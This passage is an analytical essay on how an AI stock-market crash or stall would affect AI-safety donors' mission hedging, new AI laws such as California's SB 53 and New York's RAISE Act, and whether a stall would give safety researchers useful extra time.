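Todd thought such a crash could easily happen. In May 2024, option prices implied about a 15 percent chance that Nvidia's shares would lose more than half their value within a year. The shares had fallen that far three times since 2018.

Some donors hold AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means owning investments that pay well when a problem is getting worse. They have more to spend if AI advances quickly and the danger grows, and less if AI stalls and the need is less urgent. The plan works poorly if share prices crash but the technology is unaffected, because the donors lose money and the danger is unchanged.

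One reader of Todd's essay compared these donors to climate campaigners who invest in oil companies, and said that people who hope to give away a fortune in AI shares will be reluctant to support stopping AI. Todd admitted that he worried about the bias and how it looked. But he estimated that if transformative AI arrived, AI companies might grow from 5 percent of the stock market to more than half of it. Someone who held only the market as a whole would then have given up about 90 percent of what AI shares would have earned. He also argued that selling would not solve the credibility problem, because advocates would still look like alarmists after a crash. That is probably true, but selling would remove one reason to doubt their motives before a crash.

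*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post by a critic of predictions that AGI is near, forecasts a financial collapse much larger than that of FTX in 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to work on AI risk. The post says that funding will survive but that predictions of imminent AGI may lose credibility, which the critic would welcome.

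Todd also expected new laws to be harder to pass for some years, because the issue would seem less urgent. California and New York adopted their AI laws in the autumn of 2025, while people were still complaining about GPT-5, which is weak evidence against him. A crash would be a harder test. According to NPR, AI investment helped the American economy to grow at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If that investment disappeared, governments might be more anxious to revive the industry than to restrain it. On the other hand, the Democrats who won Congress in November had promised to regulate AI and slow the building of data centres, partly because voters dislike them. Some of that dislike comes from high electricity bills, which a fall in share prices wouldn't reduce.

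Laws already passed would survive a change of mood better than promises would. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the largest developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a crash could in principle exempt a company whose models were as dangerous as before, though OpenAI would have to lose 99 percent of its revenue to be exempt. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was about to open formal investigations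 of OpenAI and Anthropic.

None of these duties depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but they can still weaken. Legislators can amend a statute, and a government short of money can leave its enforcement office without staff. But repealing a law takes a vote, whereas President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in a day, and a company can drop a voluntary promise without anyone else's approval. People who expect a stall therefore have a reason to prefer modest laws now to ambitious ones later.

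### Whether a stall would buy time

A stall would also appeal to people who think AI is dangerous, because it would delay the point at which machines become hard to control and leave more time to learn how to control them. Todd called this the "saving grace" of a crash. One of his readers suggested that anyone pessimistic enough about alignment should hold investments that gain when AI shares fall, so that they would have money to spend in the scenario where there is still time to use it.

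Extra time helps only if people can work during it. Suppose researchers expected to have seven years to make AI safe, and a stall gives them ten. If each year of work by each researcher counts equally, they come out ahead only if more than

7 / 10 = 70%

of them keep their jobs. A crash that halved their donors' wealth could cost more than it gained. The calculation leaves out that later work may be better than earlier work, because researchers would know more and have better models to study. That favours the stall, and it is a real difference from the winters of the past. In 2008 nobody had a program on which to test Omohundro's argument. After a crash in 2027, researchers would have today's models, and probably much cheaper computing to run them on.

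The companies could use the cheap computing too. In the comments on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers discussed how a laboratory might survive. Once a data centre is built, the price of using it can fall to little more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. A laboratory could cut its most expensive research, keep selling its existing models at lower cost and wait for investors to return. If they return quickly, the delay would be short, and companies might then spend on several years' worth of new ideas and better chips all at once.

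The post argues that campaigners should use the crash to restrict AI companies while they are financially weak, since waiting for a disaster could cost many lives and waiting longer could mean facing an industry with far more capable machines. It proposes funding groups that oppose AI for different reasons, such as lost jobs or pollution, beforehand so that they can act at the first signs of trouble. A weak industry would have less to spend on lobbying, but many legislators would see no need to restrain companies that were already laying people off. The campaign would also have to explain why a technology that had just fallen short of expectations was so dangerous. This would be easy for groups worried about water or wages, because they never claimed that AI was about to surpass people, but groups worried about extinction would need an argument that did not depend on the boom.

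Todd's more modest advice was that organisations should plan for a loss of income and advocates should consider how they would respond if public opinion turned suddenly. Advocates should also say now that a crash is possible, and be careful about hyping what AI will do soon, because hype makes the case for safety sound as if it depends on those near-term predictions. This takes almost no effort and would help most in a crash, when critics will look up what people said beforehand. It would help less in a plateau, because having predicted a fall in share prices would not excuse a failed prediction of superhuman researchers by 2027.

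In a reply to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a supporter of safety work wrote that they would like people to be as comfortable as they were before ChatGPT with stressing their uncertainty while still defending the work as worth doing. The commenter was open to the objection that so much modesty is a burden, since very few people in government were listening before ChatGPT.
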